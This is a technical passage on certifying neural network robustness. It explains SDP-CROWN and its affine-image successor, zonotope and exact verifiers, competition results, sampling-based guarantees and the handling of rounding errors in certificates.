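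α-CROWN can also take a ball or an ellipsoid as its input set, but it uses this shape only when it bounds a linear function of the input. The lines around each ReLU come from intervals, so they have to be valid for the whole box of pre-activations. The smallest box around a ball of radius r touches the ball on every side, but its corners are √n r from the centre in n dimensions. With 100 neurons, the corners are ten times as far from the centre as any point in the ball.

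Consider a network that adds up 100 neurons, each with its own input:

y = ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀)

Let the inputs lie in the ball of radius 1 around zero. The largest possible output is 10, which the network gives when every input is 0.1. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so each upper line is 0.5xᵢ + 0.5, and

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + 50

The sum of the inputs is at most 10, so the bound is 55. The constant 50 is needed only at corners of the box, where every input is 1 or −1, and these lie far outside the ball. Optimizing α cannot tighten this bound, because it uses only upper lines.

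### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues (2025) keep α-CROWN's backward pass and slopes but recompute the constant term for a ball. Suppose the pre-activations h of one layer lie in a ball with centre ĥ and radius ρ, and let c be the vector of weights on the ReLU outputs. Their theorem states that, for any vector of slopes g and any λ > 0,

cᵀReLU(h) ≥ gᵀh − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ĥ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

where φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λĥᵢ, gᵢ + λĥᵢ, 0}

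Applying the theorem to −c gives an upper bound.

Chiu and colleagues derive this from a semidefinite program, but the S-procedure gives a shorter proof. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖h − ĥ‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to cᵀReLU(h) − gᵀh gives a lower bound on that expression. The result splits into a constant, −½λ(ρ² − ‖ĥ‖²), and one term per neuron. Each neuron's term is one parabola for hᵢ ≥ 0 and another for hᵢ ≤ 0:

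- for hᵢ ≥ 0, the minimum is −min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λĥᵢ, 0}²/(2λ)
- for hᵢ ≤ 0, the minimum is −min{gᵢ + λĥᵢ, 0}²/(2λ)

The lower of these two values is −φᵢ²/(2λ), and adding up all the terms gives the theorem.

SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer, the multiplier λ, whereas a full semidefinite program has on the order of n² variables for a layer of n neurons. SDP-CROWN optimises λ and the slopes together by gradient steps.

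The theorem can prove the exact bound for the example network. To bound −y from below, set c = (−1, 1). The pre-activations lie in the disc with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.707, so ρ² and ‖ĥ‖² are both 0.5 and the first term in the brackets is zero. With slopes g = (−0.75, 0.75) and λ = 0.5,

φ₁ = min{−0.5, −0.5, 0} = −0.5

φ₂ = min{0, 1, 0} = 0

The constant term is therefore −½ × 0.25/0.5 = −0.25, and

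−y ≥ −0.75h₁ + 0.75h₂ − 0.25 = −1.5x₂ − 0.25 ≥ −1

So y is at most 1, which is the true maximum.

The slopes in this proof are free. Standard SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN's lines, which fixes the slope for h₁ at −0.854. With that slope, the best bound is 1.036, slightly worse than α-CROWN's 1.030. An extended version of SDP-CROWN also uses the intervals, but with the same fixed slope it only matches α-CROWN's 1.030. Chiu and colleagues mention free slopes as a possible extension in the SDP-CROWN paper and adopt them in their next paper.

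### Balls centred on zero

The formula is simpler if the ball's centre is zero. The best choice of λ then gives the constant term

−ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖₂

while α-CROWN's constant term is

−ρ‖min{g, 0}‖₁

where each minimum is taken entry by entry. With α-CROWN's slopes, the two vectors inside the norms are the same. The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries, while the ℓ2 norm ‖·‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. For n entries, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √n times as large, which is the same factor as for the corners of the box. If only one entry is non-zero, the two norms are equal and SDP-CROWN gains nothing.

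In the network that adds up 100 neurons, the vector has 100 entries of −0.5. Its ℓ1 norm is 50 and its ℓ2 norm is 5, so the bound becomes

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + 5 ≤ 10

which is exact. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a ball centred on zero, no better constant term exists for any given slopes. They have no such guarantee for other centres, where they rely on experiments.

They also work through a network with two hidden layers that computes −|x₁ − x₂| when both inputs are non-negative. Over the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), linear bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2. SDP-CROWN gives the true minimum, −√2 (about −1.414). The second hidden layer's ball is centred on zero here, although the input disc is not.

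### Carrying the ball through the layers

Each hidden layer needs its own ball. SDP-CROWN multiplies the radius by the spectral norm of each weight matrix, as in Lipschitz certification. The centre should follow the network's computation, including the ReLUs.

The paper's formula omits the ReLUs when calculating the centre, which is correct only if they do not change the centre's values. Suppose a chain of neurons has weights of 1 and its input lies within 0.5 of −5. The first ReLU always outputs 0, so the second pre-activation is always 0, but the published formula would place it within 0.5 of −5. Code that implements the formula as written could therefore issue false certificates. The follow-up paper avoids the problem by starting each layer from an enclosure of the previous layer's ReLU outputs.

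A ball has the same width in every direction, even if some neurons vary much more than others. SDP-CROWN can use an upright ellipsoid instead. Let the ellipsoid entering a layer have half-axes d, and let D be the diagonal matrix with these entries. Neuron i can move by aᵢ, the length of row i of WD. An upright ellipsoid with half-axes aᵢ is generally too small to contain the tilted image, so the method multiplies all of them by

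κ = ‖diag(a)⁻¹WD‖

where diag(a) is the diagonal matrix with entries aᵢ. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns the unit disc into a tilted ellipse with an area of 3.14. The disc around it has a radius of 1.618 and an area of 8.22. The upright ellipse has half-axes of 0.851 and 1.902 and an area of 5.08.

### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on classifiers trained to have a small product of spectral norms. The table shows verified accuracy on 200 test images for noise in a ball, with the average time per image in brackets. The ceiling is the share of images on which attacks failed to cause an error, so no sound method can verify a larger share.

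| Network and noise radius | Ceiling | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 36.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 77.5% |
| MNIST, MLP, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 29% |

On ConvLarge, splitting the problem into cases raises α-CROWN's result to only about 5%. The simple Lipschitz product does much better than α-CROWN on all four networks because it treats the noise as a ball throughout. SDP-CROWN combines this ball with the detail of the linear bounds and comes within nine percentage points of the ceiling on ConvLarge.

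The result is weaker for the small MNIST network, which has about 1,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images, while three methods that split the problem into cases certified 36% to 41%. A full semidefinite program certified 53% but took about 18 minutes per image. For a network this small, SDP-CROWN is faster than the full program but its bounds are much looser.

The 53% figure is doubtful, though. The follow-up paper reports a ceiling of 50.5% for this network at the same noise radius, and the same 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. A sound method cannot certify 53% of the images if attacks succeed on 49.5% of them. Either the test conditions differed or one of the figures is wrong.

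The training also makes the networks less accurate. ConvSmall, whose product of norms is 1.14, classifies 87.5% of clean MNIST images correctly. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture classifies 98.5% correctly, but its product of norms is 1,132. A method that works only when this product is small therefore excludes many of the more accurate networks.

### Geometric loss and functional loss

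In their 2026 paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of slack in linear bounds. Geometric loss arises when a method replaces a layer's true set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the method's linear bound is looser than necessary even for this larger set.

α-CROWN has no functional loss, because its linear bounds reach the true minimum of the weighted ReLU outputs over the box. Its geometric loss can be large because the box includes all the corners. SDP-CROWN has less geometric loss but can have functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centred on zero. The example network shows functional loss on its own. SDP-CROWN represents the disc of pre-activations exactly, so there is no geometric loss, but the inherited slope prevents the bound from going below 1.030.

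Geometric loss occurs again when an upright ellipsoid has to enclose a thin, tilted one. If we rescale each axis by the upright ellipsoid's half-axes, the enclosure is too wide in the thinnest direction by a factor equal to the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For the two sensor errors with variance 2 and covariance 1.9, this factor is 6.2, as mentioned earlier. It becomes very large when several neurons respond to the input in nearly the same way.

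This can undo SDP-CROWN's advantage. Suppose the network that adds up 100 neurons has one more input, x₀, which feeds another 100 neurons that each compute ReLU(x₀) and have an output weight of −0.01. The inputs still lie in a ball of radius 1 around zero, and the largest output is still 10. But the 100 identical rows give the weight matrix a spectral norm of 10, so SDP-CROWN encloses the pre-activations in a ball of radius 10. This raises its constant term from 5 to 50 and its bound from 10 to 55, which is no better than α-CROWN's bound. Adding the intervals does not help, because both the box and the larger ball contain the point where the original 100 pre-activations are all 1 and the others are 0.

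### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

The newer method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted ellipsoid instead of replacing it with an upright one. It describes the pre-activations as h = Wz + b, where z lies in the upright ellipsoid from the previous layer. It also keeps the intervals and the upright ellipsoid around h. The linear bound has to hold only where all three sets overlap.

For an ellipsoidal input set, this scheme describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the affine step adds no new geometric loss, but the slack from earlier layers remains. The scheme also handles a tilted noise ellipsoid E(c, P) if W⁰Γ replaces W⁰, as in Lipschitz certification.

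To use the tilted ellipsoid, the method gives each neuron j its own multiplier λⱼ. The proof for SDP-CROWN used the fact that λ‖h − ĥ‖² is at most λρ² inside the ball. The new version needs a number σ that is at least as large as

λ₁(h₁ − ĥ₁)² + … + λₘ(hₘ − ĥₘ)²

for every h in the tilted ellipsoid, where m is the number of neurons. Every such h can be written as ĥ + WDu, with u no longer than 1. The sum then equals uᵀMu, where

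M = DWᵀΛWD

and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. So σ has to be at least the largest eigenvalue of M, which means that σI − M must have no negative eigenvalues. Leaving out the terms for the intervals and the upright ellipsoid, the constant term becomes

−½[σ − Σλⱼĥⱼ² + Σφⱼ²/λⱼ]

where φⱼ has the same formula as before but uses λⱼ. Earlier SDP-CROWN amounts to using one λ for all neurons and setting σ = λ‖WD‖².

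Separate multipliers solve the problem with the 100 identical neurons. Those neurons have φⱼ = 0, so their multipliers can be almost zero, and their identical rows then hardly affect σ. With λⱼ = 5 for the other 100 neurons, σ is 5, the constant term in the upper bound is ½(5 + 100 × 0.25/5) = 5, and the bound is 10 again.

### Replacing the matrix constraint

For a colour image from CIFAR-10, M has 3,072 rows in the first layer. Enforcing the eigenvalue condition exactly at each optimisation step would bring back the cost that SDP-CROWN was designed to avoid. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a condition on the rows, called scaled diagonal dominance. They choose positive numbers lᵢ and require

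σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|

for every row i, where the sum runs over all j other than i. By Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds eigenvalues using row sums, σ is then at least as large as every eigenvalue of M.

The scaling affects how tight the condition is. For example, if M has rows (4, 1) and (1, 0.25), its largest eigenvalue is 4.25. The condition requires σ ≥ 5 when l₁ = l₂, but only σ ≥ 4.25, the exact bound, when l₁ = 4l₂. The program optimises the lᵢ together with the multipliers and slopes.

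The condition can be too strict if M has negative entries, because it uses their absolute values. For example, the 3×3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of 1.5, but no scaling allows a σ below 2.

The calculation takes much less computing for convolutional layers, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image and so most entries of M are zero. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, a pixel can only interact with others in a 7-by-7 area around it, so for a colour image each row of M has at most 147 non-zero entries out of 3,072. An estimator with ten sensor inputs would not need this shortcut, because its first-layer M has only ten rows and a computer can find the largest eigenvalue directly.

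The method also optimises the slopes g freely, which reduces functional loss. In the example network, this change lowers the bound from 1.030 to 1.

### Results on networks without Lipschitz regularization

The table shows verified accuracy and average time per image on the five networks mentioned earlier for which Lipschitz certification fails on every image. Their products of norms range from 325 to 1,132. "NOR" marks ordinary training and "Adv" adversarial training. The method in the last column adds branch and bound, which here fixes unstable neurons as on or off, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

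| Network and noise radius | Ceiling | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small Adv, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
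| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

On CNN-A-Adv, affine-image SDP-CROWN certifies more than four times as many images as its predecessor but takes three times as long. Adding splitting raises the certified share to 49%. Adding splitting to α-CROWN certified only 12.5% and took 122 seconds per image, so tighter bounds helped much more than splitting did. The 14.5-percentage-point gap between 49% and the ceiling includes both robust images that the method could not certify and images on which a stronger attack might succeed.

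Splitting would normally require the program to recalculate the computationally intensive matrix term for each case. Chiu and colleagues instead compute the term once, for the unsplit problem, and keep its multipliers fixed. Each case starts from the slopes and other multipliers of the case it was split from.

The experiments use the tilted ellipsoid only in the first layer of these networks. In an ablation, free slopes tighten the earlier bounds, the tilted ellipsoid tightens them further, and optimizing the lᵢ gives the best result. The advantage grows with the noise radius.

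On the networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method's verified accuracy is 2 to 11.5 percentage points higher than that of the earlier SDP-CROWN. Both methods use the same balls on these networks, so the gain cannot come from the tilted ellipsoid. On ConvLarge, verified accuracy rises from 63.5% to 66.5%, or to 70.5% with splitting, and the ceiling is 72.5%. The new method is also faster on ConvLarge, taking 7.7 seconds per image without splitting, while the old one takes 38.5 seconds on the same hardware.

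All these tests use image classifiers, and the method currently supports only ReLU networks. For a sensor model with tanh activations, engineers can still use CROWN's tangents and chords with an ellipsoidal input set, but CROWN bounds each hidden neuron with a separate interval, which leaves out the ellipsoid's joint limit on the neurons.

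## How other certification methods compare

Several methods besides ellipsoids can certify a prediction. Zonotope methods use flat-sided sets to track the dependence between neurons, exact methods search through the neurons' on-off patterns, and statistical methods draw random samples. On the example network, which of the fast methods gives the tightest bound depends on the shape of the noise.

### Zonotopes

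A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. These are the sets behind affine arithmetic, whose shared variables are the factors βᵢ. A box has one generator along each axis, and tilted generators can describe correlated errors. An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and each gᵢ into Wgᵢ.

Each factor βᵢ represents the same quantity in every layer, so opposite effects of one sensor can cancel. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, picture a zonotope as the shadow of a cube whose coordinates are the βᵢ. Each layer changes the shadow but not the cube's original coordinates.

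At an unstable neuron, where the pre-activation ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual zonotope method corresponds to affine arithmetic with τ = 1. The method replaces ReLU with a line of slope m = u/(u − l) and adds a generator of length m|l|/2 for the error.

For the example network with box noise of half-width 0.5, the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and x₂ = 0.5β₂, and the method gives

y = 0.75β₂ + 0.1875β₃ − 0.1875β₄

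which is the range of ±1.125 found earlier.

The same construction works for tanh. In *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff set the slope m to that of the line through the function's two end points. The error is largest or smallest either at an end point or where the slope of tanh equals m, at tanh(h) = ±√(1 − m). With tanh in place of ReLU and the same box of noise, this gives an output range of ±0.931. The true range is ±0.924, and IBP gives ±1.367.

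Zonotopes have flat faces, so a program has to enclose a disc of noise in a square or another polygon before it can start.

### Refining the input set and training with zonotopes

Because the input and the output share their factors, a limit on the output translates into a limit on the input. Koller, Ladner and Althoff use this to discard inputs that the current bound already proves safe. Suppose the example network must keep its output below 1.05, which the bound of 1.125 does not prove. The refinement takes three steps:

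1. The zonotope gives y ≤ 0.75β₂ + 0.375. An output of 1.05 or more needs β₂ ≥ 0.9, so only inputs with x₂ ≥ 0.45 can be unsafe.
2. On this strip the first neuron is always on, and the second has a pre-activation between −0.5 and 0.55. A new zonotope gives y ≤ 0.476x₁ + 1.524x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, an unsafe output needs x₁ ≥ 0.605.
3. Both neurons are now always on, so y = 2x₂ ≤ 1 and no unsafe input remains.

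The maximum of the bound in step 2 is 1.238, which is looser than the original 1.125. The step still helps because it rules out different inputs.

If the algorithm cannot rule out unsafe inputs, it splits the set and refines each part. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. On a sentence-classification benchmark, it cut the number from 4,402 to 1,529 and raised the share of solved problems from 80.8% to 89.2%.

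Training can also make the zonotopes smaller. IBP training uses only the worst scores that the bounds allow, whereas the set-based training of Koller and colleagues penalises the size of the whole output zonotope. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to controllers. For the network that estimates future rewards, the loss is

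½(c − t)² + (η/ε) ln D

where t is the target, c and D are the centre and the diameter of the output set, ε is the noise size and η sets the weight on robustness. Because of the logarithm, halving the diameter lowers the loss by the same amount whether the set is large or small. Verifiers could certify the resulting controllers for input noise up to nine times larger than with standard training.

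### Exact methods

A mixed-integer program describes each unstable neuron exactly with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ua, z ≤ h − l(1 − a)

These conditions leave only z = h if a = 1 and z = 0 if a = 0. For box noise, everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so a standard solver can find the true maximum of the output.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation has the same upper line as CROWN and gives an upper bound of 1.125 on the example with box noise. The solver then branches on one neuron at a time. If the first neuron is on, y is at most h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, which is at most 1. If it is off, y cannot be positive. A single split therefore proves the exact upper bound of 1.

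Fast verifiers also split the problem into cases, but they bound each case with linear bounds or zonotopes instead of a linear programming solver. α,β-CROWN splits on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation h and adds each condition, h ≥ 0 or h ≤ 0, to its linear bound with a multiplier β. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones.

For small networks an exact method can cost very little. Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, study an analog circuit that classifies flowers with eight hidden neurons. Its components deviate slightly from their design, which acts like noise inside the network. Of the 69 test flowers that the trained network classifies correctly, zonotopes certified 59 and splitting at every ReLU certified 63. Splitting took 0.18 seconds and the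 zonotopes 0.27, although the two programs use different languages. (The splitting method is exact for ReLU but still approximates the component errors.)

### Competition results

The annual verification competition compares such tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The best tool on each benchmark earns 100 points, so the highest possible score in 2026 was 2,400.

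| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and exact search | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1,056 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |

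SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, found almost as many violations as the leaders but proved only about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple having results on fewer benchmarks, and the rest shows how much a verifier gains from splitting and careful tuning. CORA, the toolbox containing Koller and colleagues' refinement, has results on only 13 benchmarks, which lowers its total. A two-person team built Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

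The benchmark closest to a sensor model comes from Collins Aerospace. Its networks estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from recent sensor readings, with errors of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the inputs. Koller and colleagues solved all 62 problems in the 2024 version, as α,β-CROWN had done in that year's competition.

Exact verification still fails on some larger networks. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from image classifiers trained for certification. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 problems remained undecided. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, 14% of problems remained undecided.

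Most competition benchmarks give each input its own range, so the noise set is a box. The rankings are therefore little evidence of how the tools would handle an ellipsoid.

### Disc noise and box noise on the example

The table gives the largest output each method allows for the example network. The disc has radius 0.5 and the box has half-width 0.5, and both are centered on the reading (0.5, 0).

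| Method | Disc noise | Box noise |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5, or 1.207 with an exact first layer | 1.5 |
| Ball carried through the layers | 1 | 1.414 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 1.030 | 1.125 |
| Zonotope | 1.125, from the enclosing square | 1.125 |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | 1 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 |

The ball method has to enclose the box in a disc of radius 0.707, which reaches the box's corners. The product of the spectral norms is 2, so the output bound is 2 × 0.707 = 1.414. Most of the excess over the true maximum on the box comes from the larger input set, because outputs on the disc actually reach 1.366.

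With a permitted range of ±1.2, the ball method certifies the prediction for the disc but not for the box, while linear bounds certify both. Using the wrong shape loosens the bounds more as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, a ball around a box has a radius 3.2 times the box's half-width. Linear bounds or zonotopes are therefore a better starting point for engineers with guaranteed tolerances for each sensor. For those with a confidence ellipsoid, it is better to keep it an ellipsoid for as long as possible. The semidefinite program accepts either shape directly, so its row doesn't change, but it is much slower.

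### The output's shape and the safety condition

The shape of the output set also matters. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) argue in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* that even the tightest output set of a given shape can extend outside the safe region when every actual output is safe.

One example applies ReLU to each of two inputs. The inputs fill a diamond with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and an output is safe if y₂ ≥ −0.5. ReLU maps the lower half of the diamond onto its horizontal diagonal, which leaves a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Every output is safe because y₂ ≥ 0 throughout the triangle. But the smallest disc around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, so it includes unsafe points down to y₂ = −1 and can't certify the outputs as safe.

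A larger disc, with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25, passes because it still contains the triangle and its lowest point is at y₂ = −0.5. The smallest set is therefore not always the best one for proving safety. This affects any method that minimises the volume of an output ellipsoid before comparing it with the safe region, including DeepSDP with its standard objective.

Bounding the safety condition directly, as with the linear limits in DeepSDP, avoids the problem. In this example, y₂ is the output of a ReLU, so it is at least 0, which completes the proof. Even IBP succeeds, because its box [0, 2] × [0, 1] has a flat lower side at y₂ = 0.

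Bounding the condition directly loses information about where the output is. The bound y₂ ≥ 0 does not restrict y₁, so a fault detector could not use it to judge a new reading. If the safe region changes, the user may also have to run the program again.

Anderson and Sojoudi propose maximising the set's safety margin minus λ times a penalty for its size. With λ = 0, the disc in the example would grow without limit, because moving its centre upwards keeps raising its lowest point towards 0. In a test on a random network with five inputs, the margin was 42.72 without the penalty and 42.48 with a strong one, which gave a far smaller set. They warn that the penalty can reduce the margin more when the chosen shape fits the outputs poorly.

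### Guarantees from sampling

Anderson and Sojoudi compute these sets by scenario optimization, which needs no bounds on the neurons. The method draws N random inputs, runs the network on them and finds the best set of the chosen shape that contains all N outputs. Suppose the set has k adjustable parameters, such as the three numbers that describe a disc. If the optimization problem is convex and

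N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k)

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the set contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and k = 3, this requires 291 samples, however deep the network is.

A probabilistic bound can be tighter than a worst-case certificate. If Gaussian noise has the disc of radius 0.5 as its 95% ellipse, the example network's output lies within ±0.8 at least 95% of the time, while the certificate for the disc gives ±1. But sampling can miss rare failures. If one random input in 1,000 gives an unsafe output, a test of 291 random samples finds no failures about 75% of the time.

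*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2021) argues that worst-case analysis is too conservative for random noise if users can tolerate a small risk. It adds that a high-probability certificate may fail completely against an attacker, who would look for the rare inputs the certificate doesn't cover.

Conformal prediction bounds the next prediction error by ranking the errors from a set of calibration cases and using one of the largest as a threshold. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a common misunderstanding of the usual threshold for 95% coverage, which achieves that coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases, the threshold has a 43.6% chance of covering less than 95% of new cases.

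Using a higher-ranked error as the threshold fixes this. With 59 cases and the largest error as the threshold, coverage is at least 95% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Huang and colleagues apply this to dynamical systems by recording the largest scaled prediction error of each whole trajectory. One threshold then covers every time step, and the number of trajectories needed does not grow with the length of the forecast. They add a zonotope of this size to their model's predicted set.

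A fault detector could set its threshold in the same way from healthy recordings. The threshold would include the network's own prediction error, which the ellipsoidal false-alarm bound omits. Consecutive errors are not independent because they share sensor readings, so the engineers would need separate stretches of data. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions change. When Huang and colleagues changed the controller and the starting states, their average coverage stayed above 99%, but sets they calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

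Randomized smoothing, a method for classifiers, replaces the network with an averaged version. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If that class has probability p > 0.5, no change to the input shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the averaged answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary, for which a shift of length s lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by s/σ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

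This certificate covers every change within the radius, but it applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network. The program has to estimate p from samples, so there is a small chance, which the user chooses, that the certificate is wrong. Each prediction also takes many runs of the network.

### Measuring conservatism by search

Kopetzki and Günnemann compare outer and inner sets. For a single output, it is simpler to compare the verifier's upper bound with the largest output found by a search for bad inputs. The bound overestimates the true maximum by at most the gap between these two values. A small gap therefore shows that the bound is tight, but a large one may come from either a loose bound or a search that missed the maximum.

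Plain random sampling often underestimates a network's largest output. The earlier network that adds up 100 ReLUs has a largest output of 10 over the ball of radius 1, but a typical random point in the ball gives about 4, because half the neurons are off. Compared with that value, an exact bound of 10 would look 2.5 times too high.

Following the gradient is better but can also get stuck. From a random start, it increases only the roughly 50 inputs whose neurons are on, because ReLU has zero slope for the others, and it ends near √50 ≈ 7.1. If all inputs start positive, it reaches 10. A fair measurement therefore uses several search methods and many starting points. SobolBox, one of the competition tools, spreads its first points evenly through the input box and then refines the best ones with global and local optimization.

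A zonotope can also help locate inputs that violate the specification. In the example with box noise, the upper bound 1.125 requires β₂ = 1, which corresponds to x₂ = 0.5. Running the network at (0.5, 0.5) gives y = 1, the true maximum. Koller and colleagues used this idea on 1,080 sentence-classification problems and found 647 violations in the first 50 iterations, compared with 257 for a simple gradient attack.

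When the output has several coordinates, engineers can repeat the comparison in each direction that matters for safety. Volume is a poorer measure, because an enclosure with a small volume can still extend too far in one direction, as the smallest disc around the triangle does.

A search cannot replace the upper bound. SobolBox also reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its description in the competition report calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

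### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

A certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct, because both the verifier and the network run on computers that round numbers. Rounding errors in the verifier and rounding errors in the network need separate fixes.

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A verifier that uses zonotopes can add the rounding error of each step as another interval. Controlling rounding error slows the computation, and PyRAT offers this control only on a CPU, not on a GPU.

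The network's arithmetic needs a bound on how far the running network can stray from the exact one. Murray uses the standard model, in which the computed result of each basic operation on numbers x and y is

(exact result)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and a is a tiny constant for results near zero. The model holds only if no number becomes too large for the format, so Murray's certifier checks this first. For a sum of 1,000 products, the error is then at most about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the same formula allows about 95%, which makes the bound nearly useless for wide layers.

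Suppose rounding changes a class margin by at most D anywhere in the noise ball, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin and r the noise radius. The usual test requires the margin at the reading to exceed Lr. A safe test requires the computed margin to exceed Lr + 2D, because rounding may raise the margin by up to D at the reading and lower it by up to D at the noisy input. Murray reduces this extra requirement for test data by running the network in higher precision. His theory covers ReLU but not tanh or the sigmoid, whose software implementations add further rounding errors.

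Another problem is that optimization solvers stop when the constraints hold approximately. In the S-procedure proof for the example network, the multipliers were 1 for the disc's inequality and 2 for the pair inequality. The sum must never be positive, but if a solver returns 0.999 instead of 1, it becomes 0.003 at x = (0.5, 1) and y = 2. No network input in the disc produces this point, but the matrix condition covers all points, so the proof fails even though the bound of 1 is true.

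In this small case, one can repair the solver's answer by rounding the multipliers to exactly 1 and 2 and checking the result with fractions. In general, the program keeps the solver's multipliers, replaces negative values with zero where a multiplier must be non-negative, and recomputes the bound with controlled rounding. It then loosens the bound enough to cover any remaining positive eigenvalue, as with the slightly enlarged ellipsoid for DeepSDP. This final calculation proves the bound, so the solver's answer need not be exact. Linear bounds need less repair, because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

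Tolerances also affect claims that a property fails. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. If the network's output for a counterexample met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

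Some errors come from ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN had one such case. Agate, a new tool, had 955, most of them probably caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. To catch false proofs, the competition includes networks with known answers, some with violations that standard attacks rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.
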